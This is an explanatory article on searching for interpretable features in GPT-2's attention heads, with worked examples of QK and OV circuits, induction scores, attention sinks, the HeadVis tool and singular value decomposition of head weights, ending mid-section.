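# Searching for interpretable features in the attention heads of GPT-2, and why they are hard to find

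## What an attention head computes and what a feature in it would be

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000) and predicts the next token. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes how Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. The smallest of its four sizes, GPT-2 small, is tiny compared with current systems, and anyone can download its weights and run it on a laptop. It has therefore become a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

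Attention heads are the parts of the model that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and researchers have tried since 2019 to describe in plain words what each one does. Careful tests have supported descriptions of a few heads, but most seem either to do several things or to be hard to describe.

The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block of simpler units called neurons. L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. Every position in the text has a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Heads and neurons read from this vector and add their results to it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes the vector that reaches a given layer as exactly the sum of the token vector,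 the position vector and everything that earlier components wrote at that position. A later component cannot overwrite what an earlier one wrote, but it can cancel it by adding its negative.

### One head, step by step

In the formulas below, xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. A head has four learned matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn the stream's 768 numbers into 64, and W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768. The formulas omit the constant bias terms and layer normalization, a rescaling that the model applies to the stream before each head reads it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that all of this rescaling except one division can merge into the neighbouring weights, so omitting it matters less than it may seem.

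The head first computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The score between a position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of the head's dimension (here √64 = 8):

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / 8

GPT-2 is a causal model, which means that no position has access to later ones. The score of any later position is therefore minus infinity. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

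aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running over positions 1 to i

Finally the head averages the values with these weights, and W_O maps the average back into the residual stream:

hᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

The model adds hᵢ to the stream at position i. All 12 heads in a layer do this in parallel from the same input, and their outputs add up.

Take the text "Rome is old", one token per word, and a head at work on the third position. Suppose its query has dot products of 16, 0 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. To keep the rest of the arithmetic short, let the values have two numbers instead of 64: (1, 0) for "Rome", (0, 1) for "is" and (−1, 1) for "old". The weighted average is

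0.79 × (1, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 1) + 0.11 × (−1, 1) ≈ (0.68, 0.21)

If the residual stream had three dimensions and W_O mapped a pair (a, b) to (a, b, 2a − b), the head would add the vector (0.68, 0.21, 1.15) at "old".

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 7, 5 and 5 would have given the same weights. Raising the top score from 2 to 4 would have increased its weight to 0.96. Because the weights must sum to one, a head must always attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that when nothing in the text matches, heads sometimes attend to certain tokens whose value vectors are small. A head can therefore give a token a weight of 0.79 and move almost no information from it.

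### Two circuits, each of rank at most 64

Substituting the first formulas into the later ones makes the queries, keys and values disappear:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / 8, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on this rewriting. The matrix W_QK, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what it writes once it attends there. The two can be separated because the attention weights mix positions, while W_OV transforms the vector at each position in the same way regardless of where the result is sent. If we run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the head's output in the second run is a linear function of its inputs (layer normalization aside), which makes it far easier to study.

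The split also limits what a head can do. In toy models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit has access to the whole phrase, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

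Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each has a much lower rank, meaning that it acts in far fewer independent directions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) explains that both factors of W_QK map into the head's space, so the rank of their product cannot exceed that space's dimension. That dimension is 64 in GPT-2 small, so at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream make no difference to the score on the query side, and the same is true on the key side. The OV circuit likewise reads from at most 64 dimensions and writes into at most 64.

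A matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 simple pieces, and for the QK circuit each piece has a natural reading. The score becomes

sᵢⱼ = (1/8) Σᵣ σᵣ (uᵣ · xᵢ)(wᵣ · xⱼ)

where uᵣ is a direction on the query side, wᵣ its partner on the key side, and σᵣ the strength of the match. If one term dwarfed the rest, the head would have a single matching rule and the search for its meaning would come down to interpreting two directions. Trained heads are usually not like that. Wang notes that the effective rank, a count that ignores the weak pieces, is often far below 64. But O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, examined 9,512 heads in fourteen models, including all 144 in GPT-2 small, and found that trained QK matrices are generally far from rank one.

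### Three meanings of "a feature in a head"

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines features as the basic units of information in a model's activations and says that they represent "human-interpretable input properties", which makes interpretability part of the definition. It seems better to define a feature as any property of the text that the model represents or computes, usually as a direction in its activations, whether or not people can interpret it. Otherwise a property that nobody can describe would not count as a feature, and a failed search could only mean that there were no features to find.

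The phrase "a feature in a head" is ambiguous. Some researchers use it to mean a rule for where the head attends, such as "attends to the previous token". One can check such a rule against the attention weights without knowing what the head writes.

Others use "feature" to mean a direction in the head's output. The output at each position is a vector in a space of up to 64 dimensions, and some directions in that space may carry specific information, for instance that the next token is likely to be a line break. This definition does not cover where the information came from.

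The last meaning is a pair of properties, one at the query position and one at the key position, that together produce a high score. Suppose the residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by an activation z that measures how strongly the feature is present. Because the score is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector, it breaks up into a double sum:

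sᵢⱼ ≈ (1/8) Σₐ Σ_b zₐ(i) z_b(j) (dₐᵀ W_QK d_b)

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this decomposition, with extra terms for the biases. Each bracket is a fixed number that depends only on the weights and measures how strongly feature a at the query position and feature b at the key position raise or lower the score. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 such terms, so the decomposition helps only if a few of them dominate. This happens in an example text from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), where one pair interacted much more strongly than any other. But *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which studies GPT-2 small, notes that attention can depend on many interactions at once, and on the balance between positive and negative ones. It leaves interpretable descriptions of such cases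 to future work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for matching subspaces of a few dimensions instead of matching single directions, and reports interpretable ones for semantic categories in large language models.

A search for one of these can fail where a search for another succeeds. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions* makes this point about its own method, which looks for input features that matter to both the attention score and the output, although a feature that matters to one may not matter to the other.

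The clearest cases come from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, whose heads Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied in *HeadVis*. One head was known from earlier work to select answers to multiple-choice questions. Looking at where it attended gave only a vague impression of what it did, but its output was much easier to describe, since it copied content stored at the attended position in every example they examined. Another head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, which no rule about tokens would predict. The feature pairs explained this at least in part. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at the position of "a". The strongest pair joined one of these to an Ivory Coast feature on the query side. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention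 fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### When a feature counts as interpretable

In these searches, a feature is interpretable if someone can give a short description that predicts the head's behaviour on new text.

The description has to be short because a complete one can be too long to understand. For a toy model with one attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the weights and list the effect of every token on every other, which fully described the algorithm. But the table for a single OV circuit had about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

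Testing on new text matters because people can find a pattern in almost any set of examples if they look long enough. Elhage and colleagues' work on induction heads is a good example of such testing. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed that earlier occurrence and raises the probability of that token coming next. They first noticed this in a small two-layer model on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, but cautioned that one well-known paragraph was weak evidence. They then tried sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless. The heads still attended as predicted.

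Specificity and sensitivity measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires. Specificity is how often the description applies when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the description applies. (These are precision and recall if the head is treated as a detector of the described property.) Suppose a head attends strongly at 1,000 places in a body of text, a proposed description fits 500 places, and 400 of those are among the 1,000. Sensitivity is then 80%, but specificity is only 40%, so the description doesn't fit most of the places where the head attends strongly. Depending on the kind of feature, "firing" can mean an attention weight above some threshold, a large output along some direction, or a large contribution from one pair of features.

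Luger and colleagues found both kinds of error in Claude Haiku 3.5. The tokenizer splits a year into two tokens, and one head attends from the second back to the first, as from "776" to "1" in "1776". The examples fitted a rule that covered all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This is a small failure of sensitivity, and they had seen no sign of it in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

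The explanation for the head from the Ivory Coast example failed in the opposite way, holding up on constructed sentences but covering only part of what the head does. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. But in ordinary text, some of the examples on which this head was most active had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out.

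### How a head differs from a neuron

Researchers studied neurons for years before they turned to heads, and some of their habits do not carry over to heads. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer. A neuron computes the dot product of the residual stream at one position with a fixed direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds another fixed direction, scaled by the result, at the same position. Its state at a position is a single number, so one can form a guess about a neuron by collecting the tokens where this number is highest and looking for what they share.

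A head's behaviour depends on two positions, and on the competition among all the positions it could attend to. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT-2 accepts, one head has 524,800 attention weights. The head's output can also point in many directions, so two places with the same attention weight may receive quite different outputs. Luger and colleagues regard this high rank as an obstacle in its own right, because the field has little experience in interpreting high-rank objects.

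We also can't study a head's 64 coordinates individually, as we would neurons. A neuron's nonlinear function acts on that neuron alone, which gives its axis a special status. The coordinates of a query or key have no such status, because applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves every dot product, and so the model's behavior, unchanged. Each coordinate would then hold a different mixture, so what a particular coordinate represents is an accident of training.

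An attention head can write in many directions, so a head with several unrelated roles (a polysemantic head) can write the result of each role in a different direction. Later layers can then tell the results apart from that head's output alone. They need other neurons to tell apart the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, because it always writes in the same direction. A single role may also be spread over several heads, according to the hypothesis of attention superposition. Luger and colleagues use the term "attentional feature" for the single-purpose unit that a successful decomposition of an attention layer would produce. Such a unit might be a whole head, part of one, or a computation that several heads carry out together.

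## Reading where a head attends

The oldest way to study a head is to run text through the model and look at the attention weights. For each text, the weights form a triangular table called the head's attention pattern, in which each row holds one position's weights on itself and earlier positions. A researcher looks at the patterns for many texts, collects the places where the head attends most strongly, and guesses a rule that would explain them. The method needs no training, but it shows only where a head attends, not what it writes.

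In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) visualized attention patterns in GPT-2 small in the year the model was released. For single texts, they drew the pattern as lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights. L4H11 was easy to read because its lines ran mainly from each token to the one before it. Thumbnails of many heads side by side showed coarser differences. Several heads in layer 0 attended to the current position, others attended to the first token of the text, and some in deeper layers had a few sharp lines between particular tokens. For L8H6, which attends to items in lists, Vig and Belinkov also used a view that splits a score into the 64 products that add up to the dot product of query and key. This view shows how the model computed the score, but the individual products need not be meaningful, because the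 individual coordinates of a query or key have no special status.

### Patterns over a whole corpus

To get beyond single texts, Vig and Belinkov sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles of English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data. They used 10,000 of the sentences for measurements. A parser labelled each word's part of speech and its dependency relations, which are grammatical links such as the one between a verb and its subject. For each head they then computed the share of attention that went to each part of speech, and the share that joined two tokens in a dependency relation:

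dependency alignment = Σ aᵢⱼ · dep(i, j) / Σ aᵢⱼ

Here dep(i, j) is 1 if a dependency links the two tokens and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all pairs of positions in all sentences, except those where the attention goes to the first token of the sentence, which made up 57% of all attention.

For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than twice the average share of attention across heads. Nouns received 43% of the attention in L9H0, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. The five heads that attended most to determiners (words like "the") were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. Dependency alignment was highest in the middle layers, and the deepest layers attended over the longest distances.

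These averages are easy to misread, because a head can align with dependency relations without specialising in syntax. L4H11 had the highest dependency alignment of all 144 heads, 0.42, but it attends to the previous token whatever the words are. Vig and Belinkov measured how much each head's pattern varied from text to text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L4H11 had a value of only 0.004. Its alignment was high because English word order often puts related words next to each other, and in this corpus two adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation.

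L5H1 attended over the longest average distance of any head, 14.2 tokens in sentences that averaged 27.7, yet its attention was among the most concentrated. In the examples examined, it attended to individual words in repeated phrases.

To look for rules, they ranked the sentences by the largest single attention weight that a head produced in each. In the top sentences, L10H10 attended from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates, L11H2 from a comma to the place name before it, and L11H10 from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In each case the attended word would help predict the next token. After "Marietta," for example, the model has to name the state. Other heads picked out dates, nicknames, passive verbs or paired punctuation. But the researchers also noted that "most heads captured multiple types of patterns", so even in 2019 a single rule per head looked like the exception.

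### Scores for patterns that already have a name

Once researchers know a pattern, they can measure it instead of looking for it by eye. The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one just before it. The duplicate-token score is the average attention to earlier occurrences of the current token. The induction score is the average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured this last kind of attention on repeated sequences of 25 random tokens and averaged the result over ten examples.

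A shorter sequence is enough to show the calculation. Take a start marker followed by "cup moss nine cup moss nine". In the second copy, "cup" is at position 5, and its earlier occurrence is at position 2, so the induction target is "moss" at position 3. Suppose a head has these attention weights in the second copy:

| Position | To the token after the earlier occurrence | To the earlier occurrence | To the previous token | To the start marker |
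|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, "cup" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 6, "moss" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 7, "nine" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Its induction score is 0.80, and the other two scores, averaged over the second copy only, are both about 0.03. Without the start marker, the earlier "cup" would be the first token of the text, and a head that attends to the first token by default would get an inflated duplicate-token score.

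A perfect match throughout would give an induction score of 1. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) pairs this score with a copying score, because an attention pattern does not show whether the head copies what it attends to. The open-source library TransformerLens has ready-made detectors for all three patterns, documented under *transformer_lens.head_detector module*.

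*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports induction scores in GPT-2 small of 0.93 for L5H5, 0.92 for L6H9 and 0.90 for L7H10. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. L9H9 scored 0.45, and L10H10, where Vig and Belinkov had seen acronyms, scored 0.15. Both belong to a group of heads that earlier studies had described as copying names, so a moderate score can come from a related role rather than weak induction.

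Scores also depend on the test sequence. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes three duplicate-token heads in layer 0. One of them, L0H1, attends mainly to nearby copies, and its attention falls off exponentially with distance. Its duplicate-token score should therefore be lower on a sequence with a longer gap between repeats. Duplicate-token heads are also hard to recognise on ordinary sentences. If no word recurs, the only token identical to the current one is the token itself, so the head appears to attend to its own position.

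A high score is good evidence that a head can do something, but poor evidence that it does nothing else, since random tokens contain little else for it to respond to. Saanum (2025) found that the attention of some heads classed as induction heads also depends on the tokens before the repeated one, which the basic score does not measure. Researchers can also only write scores for patterns they have already thought of, so Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated attention patterns as images and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of them. They then grouped the patterns by the vision model's internal representations. They studied StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, and there is no comparable work on GPT-2 at the same scale. Even with automatic grouping, researchers still have to work out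 what each group of patterns is for.

### HeadVis

HeadVis is an interactive tool that Anthropic released in May 2026. Luger and colleagues built it to study heads on the full range of text, because heads often behave differently there than on prompts written for one task. It first shows a scatter plot of all the heads in a model. Users can plot any score on either axis to look for heads with extreme values, which are often interpretable. For a chosen head, it displays examples from a large body of text, grouped by their largest attention weight. For any pair of tokens, it can list the feature pairs that contributed most to the attention score and the features that contributed most to the output. Users of the internal version can also type their own text and see how the head responds.

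The cases below are from Claude Haiku 3.5 and use a learned dictionary of 10 million features. The open-source version works with other models if the user supplies the underlying computations.

#### Fuzzy induction

The researchers first looked for induction heads by computing an induction score on ordinary text. In early layers, these heads mostly copied literally. In the middle layers, the researchers found heads that matched tokens more loosely, which the score partly misses because it counts only identical tokens.

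One of these heads attended most strongly at the word "gleam" in a poem. Both tokens of "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction could not explain this, because "gleam" had not occurred before. The strongest query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and its key-side partner represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matched a sound, whereas an ordinary induction head would match a token, using the features "the current token is X" on the query side and "the token after X" on the key side.

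The output was the same as in ordinary induction. The head read "the current token is a line break" at the attended position and wrote a feature that raises the probability of a line break. So all the fuzziness was in the QK circuit, and the head then copied the attended token. The researchers found similar heads that matched words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

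#### Same-set suppression

The head from the Ivory Coast example in the previous section was much harder to interpret. The tokens it attended from and to most strongly were mainly places, with some people and sports teams. It may link related names, but in one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" and not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets.

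Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to explore this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. These results suggested a rule they called same-set suppression, in which the head attends less to items that belong with the current one. They tested this rule on the 185 sentences about cities in the previous section, and it held in 98% of them.

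To see how this happens, the researchers computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, and subtracted the average from each set. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite ones) between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47. For cities in other countries, it was close to zero. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices were applied, countries and their own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17, so the matrices turn a weak positive similarity into a negative one. This lowers the attention scores of the country's own cities, and because attention weights must sum to 1, the foreign city gets the most attention.

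That mechanism is very clear, but the head's ordinary examples were still hard to read, and the text about a trip to Zambia helps explain why. To trace the Zambian features at "a", the researchers looked for a head that attended from that token to Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit named earlier in the text. They found one whose OV circuit wrote exactly those features. A list of attended tokens would not have revealed this, because a head reads the residual stream at a position, and by the middle layers the stream contains much more than the token's identity.

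Being a different country from Zambia cannot be the whole reason "Ivory" attended so strongly to "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, lowered the attention to 0.10, about as low as for Zambia itself. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, which is well above 0.10, as the rule predicts, but far below the original 0.87.

### What a head does on average

A large attention weight is informative only if it is larger than usual. Some heads may attend strongly to "the" wherever it occurs, and their top examples will then tell us little about a particular text. Adler and colleagues constructed a baseline for this, which they call a mean field. They ran up to 2 million tokens of web text through GPT-2 small and tracked the 1,000 most frequent entries in its vocabulary, or token types. For each head they recorded W_st, the average attention that a query of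 type s gives to type t when t is present in the text. The baseline for a particular text rescales these averages so that they sum to one:

Âₜ = W_st / Σᵤ W_su, with u running over the types in the text

In "the old city", a head's averages for the query "city" might be 0.30 for "the", 0.20 for "old" and 0.10 for "city" itself. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives baseline weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the head gives "old" a weight of 0.80, the 0.47 above the baseline is specific to this text.

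The same idea applies to the output. Let vₜ be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to type t in this text, and let μₜ be the average of that vector over the whole corpus. The baseline predicts an output of ẑ = Σₜ Âₜ μₜ. If Aₜ is the actual attention and z the actual output, the difference is exactly

z − ẑ = Σₜ (Aₜ − Âₜ) vₜ + Σₜ Âₜ (vₜ − μₜ)

The first sum is what remains because the head attended to unusual positions, and the second is what remains because the tokens it attended to carried unusual content. An "a" that carries features of Zambia, as in the Claude Haiku 3.5 example, would contribute to the second sum.

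They then ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their outputs departed from the baseline, after averaging over texts for each query type. The top twenty included L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, the three heads with induction scores of at least 0.90, mainly because their attention was unusual. It also included five heads that copy names, such as L9H9, mainly because their content was unusual. L5H1 was not in the top twenty, but when they repeated a passage of real text, its deviation rose more than any other head's at the start of the second copy. This supports Vig and Belinkov's 2019 observation, and Adler and colleagues call L5H1 a known induction head.

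But the three highest-ranked heads, L1H8, L1H2 and L1H3, transport information about absolute position, so a large deviation doesn't guarantee that a head uses the meaning of the context. The measure also reacts to unusual input. Averaged over all heads, a related measure of deviation was 0.46 for repeated random sequences, but 0.29 for both natural text and random tokens without a repeat. The researchers attribute the result for non-repeating random tokens to token combinations that the corpus averages represent poorly.

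Four previous-token heads (L0H7, L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5) and four duplicate-token heads (L0H1, L0H2, L0H10 and L3H0) were at the bottom of the ranking. The pattern of a previous-token head is far from the baseline on a single text, but averaged over many texts it reduces to statistics about which token precedes which, and the baseline already includes those statistics. Some of the easiest heads to describe therefore have almost no deviation from the baseline, so a low rank should not count against a head.

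Their new descriptions deserve less confidence than the ranking. For L9H8, they took the eight contexts with the largest deviations and decoded each into vocabulary words. In all eight, the words gave the topic of the document, which led them to suggest that this head moves topic information. They make similar proposals for L5H2, L6H8 and L8H3, but don't claim that any is complete. L6H2, which ranked fourth, and L0H11 still have no description. All of these heads are in GPT-2 small. The same study's experiments on function vectors (head outputs that can make a model perform a task when added to an unrelated prompt) mainly used Gemma-2-2B and GPT-J.

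### Attention parked on the first token

Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token, which made up 57% of all attention and over 97% for some heads. They thought heads attend there by default when there is nothing relevant to attend to. Researchers now call this an attention sink, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how it arises in GPT-2 small.

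The explanation depends on the bias terms that the formulas in the previous section left out. A query is W_Q xᵢ + b_Q, where b_Q is a constant vector. The score therefore contains the dot product of b_Q with the key at position j, and this dot product is the same for every query. If one key aligns well with b_Q, every later position will tend to attend to it. In most heads, the key at the first position aligns well with b_Q. Layer 0's neurons give that position's vector very large values in a few coordinates, and the key weights and the query bias respond most to those coordinates.

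To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues put 300 texts of 40 tokens each (ordinary language, mathematics and code) through the model and changed one component at a time. They measured the attention from the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over the heads in layers 3 to 10.

| Change to the model | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
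| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all blocks of neurons | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's own vector | 0.561 |

The last row is the most useful for reading attention patterns. The identity of the first token makes almost no difference, so a line from a word to the first word of a sentence usually carries no information about how the two are related. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that sinks may be useful, because attention that stays on them does not mix information between the other positions.

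It is still risky to discard this attention without looking at it, because a study that ignores the first token would miss what some heads do. L1H8, L1H3 and L2H7, three of the position-moving heads that Adler and colleagues identified, attend to the start marker and write information about its position. They are in earlier layers than the heads in the table, so the two findings are compatible.

### High attention to positions that contribute little

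A large attention weight on a short value vector adds little to the output, and sinks are an extreme case of this. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted vector in BERT, an older language model whose positions can attend in both directions. They confirmed earlier findings that BERT's heads attend strongly to separator tokens, commas and periods, but found that these tokens contribute little because their value vectors tend to be short where the attention is high. For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69.

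A plot of GPT-2's attention weights can also lead to the opposite error, overlooking a token that matters because its line is faint. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, which is twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Plotting the lengths of the weighted vectors corrects for this, though even a long vector has no effect on the prediction if later components do not use it.

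### Top examples that suggest the wrong rule

The last problem is that the top examples depend on the dataset searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters handling objects such as a document or a business card. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing in common.

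Neuron 221 was not an exception. Annotators looked at groups of ten sentences from four collections of text. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in the model's activations, and 14% of the groups drawn at random. So a shared theme among a neuron's top sentences was not evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than a random direction. Part of the reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of the language, and some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

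These experiments did not involve attention heads, for which the percentages may be quite different. But ranking sentences by their largest attention weight, as Vig and Belinkov did for GPT-2, can lead to the same error. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every description on several collections of text. Vig and Belinkov used only Wikipedia, and they noted that its sentences share an encyclopedic style and that dialogue or song lyrics might produce different patterns.

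## Reading a head's weights

The examples a researcher finds for a head depend on the text searched. Researchers can avoid this dependence by studying the head's weights, which are the same for every text. They multiply out the head's OV or QK matrix, translate the result into words from the vocabulary, and check whether the words share a meaning.

### Tables from token to token

Two more matrices connect the residual stream to the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and each column is the vector that the model starts with when it reads that token. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into one number per token, called a logit. Raising a token's logit raises its probability. GPT-2 uses the same numbers for both, so W_U is W_E transposed. Elhage and colleagues use these matrices to write each circuit as a table with a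 row and a column for every token:

OV table = W_U W_OV W_E

QK table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

In the OV table, the entry in row t and column s is the amount that full attention to token s adds to the logit of token t. In the QK table, the entry in row q and column k is the attention score, before dividing by 8, of an earlier token k when the current token is q. Only entries in the same row of the QK table are comparable, because the softmax normalizes each query's scores separately.

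A head that copies has large positive numbers on the diagonal of its OV table, so attending to "cat" raises the logit of "cat". Elhage and colleagues summarised the whole table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means the tokens in the combination tend to raise their own logits. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in a toy model with one attention layer, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and appeared to copy.

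This is strong evidence of copying, but not proof. Suppose there are only two tokens. Attending to the first changes their logits by −1 and 2, and attending to the second changes them by −3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit.

Some copying also happens off the diagonal. The tokenizer may treat "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend from "R" back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph". In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words. A search for identical tokens would miss this kind of copying.

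### Singular value decomposition

These tables are far too large to read, so researchers usually break the underlying matrix into simpler pieces first. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a head's OV matrix as

W_OV = Σᵣ σᵣ uᵣ vᵣᵀ, with r running from 1 to 64

Each piece measures how far the input points along a direction vᵣ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵣ, and writes that amount along a direction uᵣ. The directions are called singular vectors. The v's all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the u's. Applying the same method to W_QK gives the 64 matching rules in the first section.

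Take a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3). Its decomposition is

σ₁ = 10, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ = (1, 0)

σ₂ = 5, v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), u₂ = (0, 1)

The input (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along v₁ and −0.8 along v₂. The first piece therefore contributes 10 × 0.6 = 6 along u₁, and the second contributes 5 × (−0.8) = −4 along u₂. Their sum is (6, −4), the same result as multiplying the input by the matrix directly.

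To interpret u₁, we take its dot product with every token's vector and list the tokens with the highest results. If "dog" has the vector (0.9, 0.1), "puppy" (0.8, −0.2) and "Tuesday" (0.1, 0.9), the results are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which suggests that this piece writes something about dogs. Reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the tokens with the lowest results matter as much as those with the highest.

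The pieces are well defined only if their singular values differ. If both values in the example were 10, we could rotate the two v's together, rotate the u's to match, and get an equally valid decomposition with different word lists. When two values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the corresponding directions.

### Themes in the singular vectors of GPT-2

Millidge and Black applied this method to GPT-2 in 2022. They used a language model to interpret the word lists (Elhelo and Geva, 2024, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*). Many OV circuits in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, gave lists with an obvious theme. The directions of L22H10 concerned writing, recordings, journals and Twitter. One direction of L22H3 had fire at one end and ice at the other, and other directions there concerned dogs or rain. But L22H2 gave some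 punctuation patterns and many lists with no clear theme. In most heads, the strongest direction just separated very common tokens from very rare ones.

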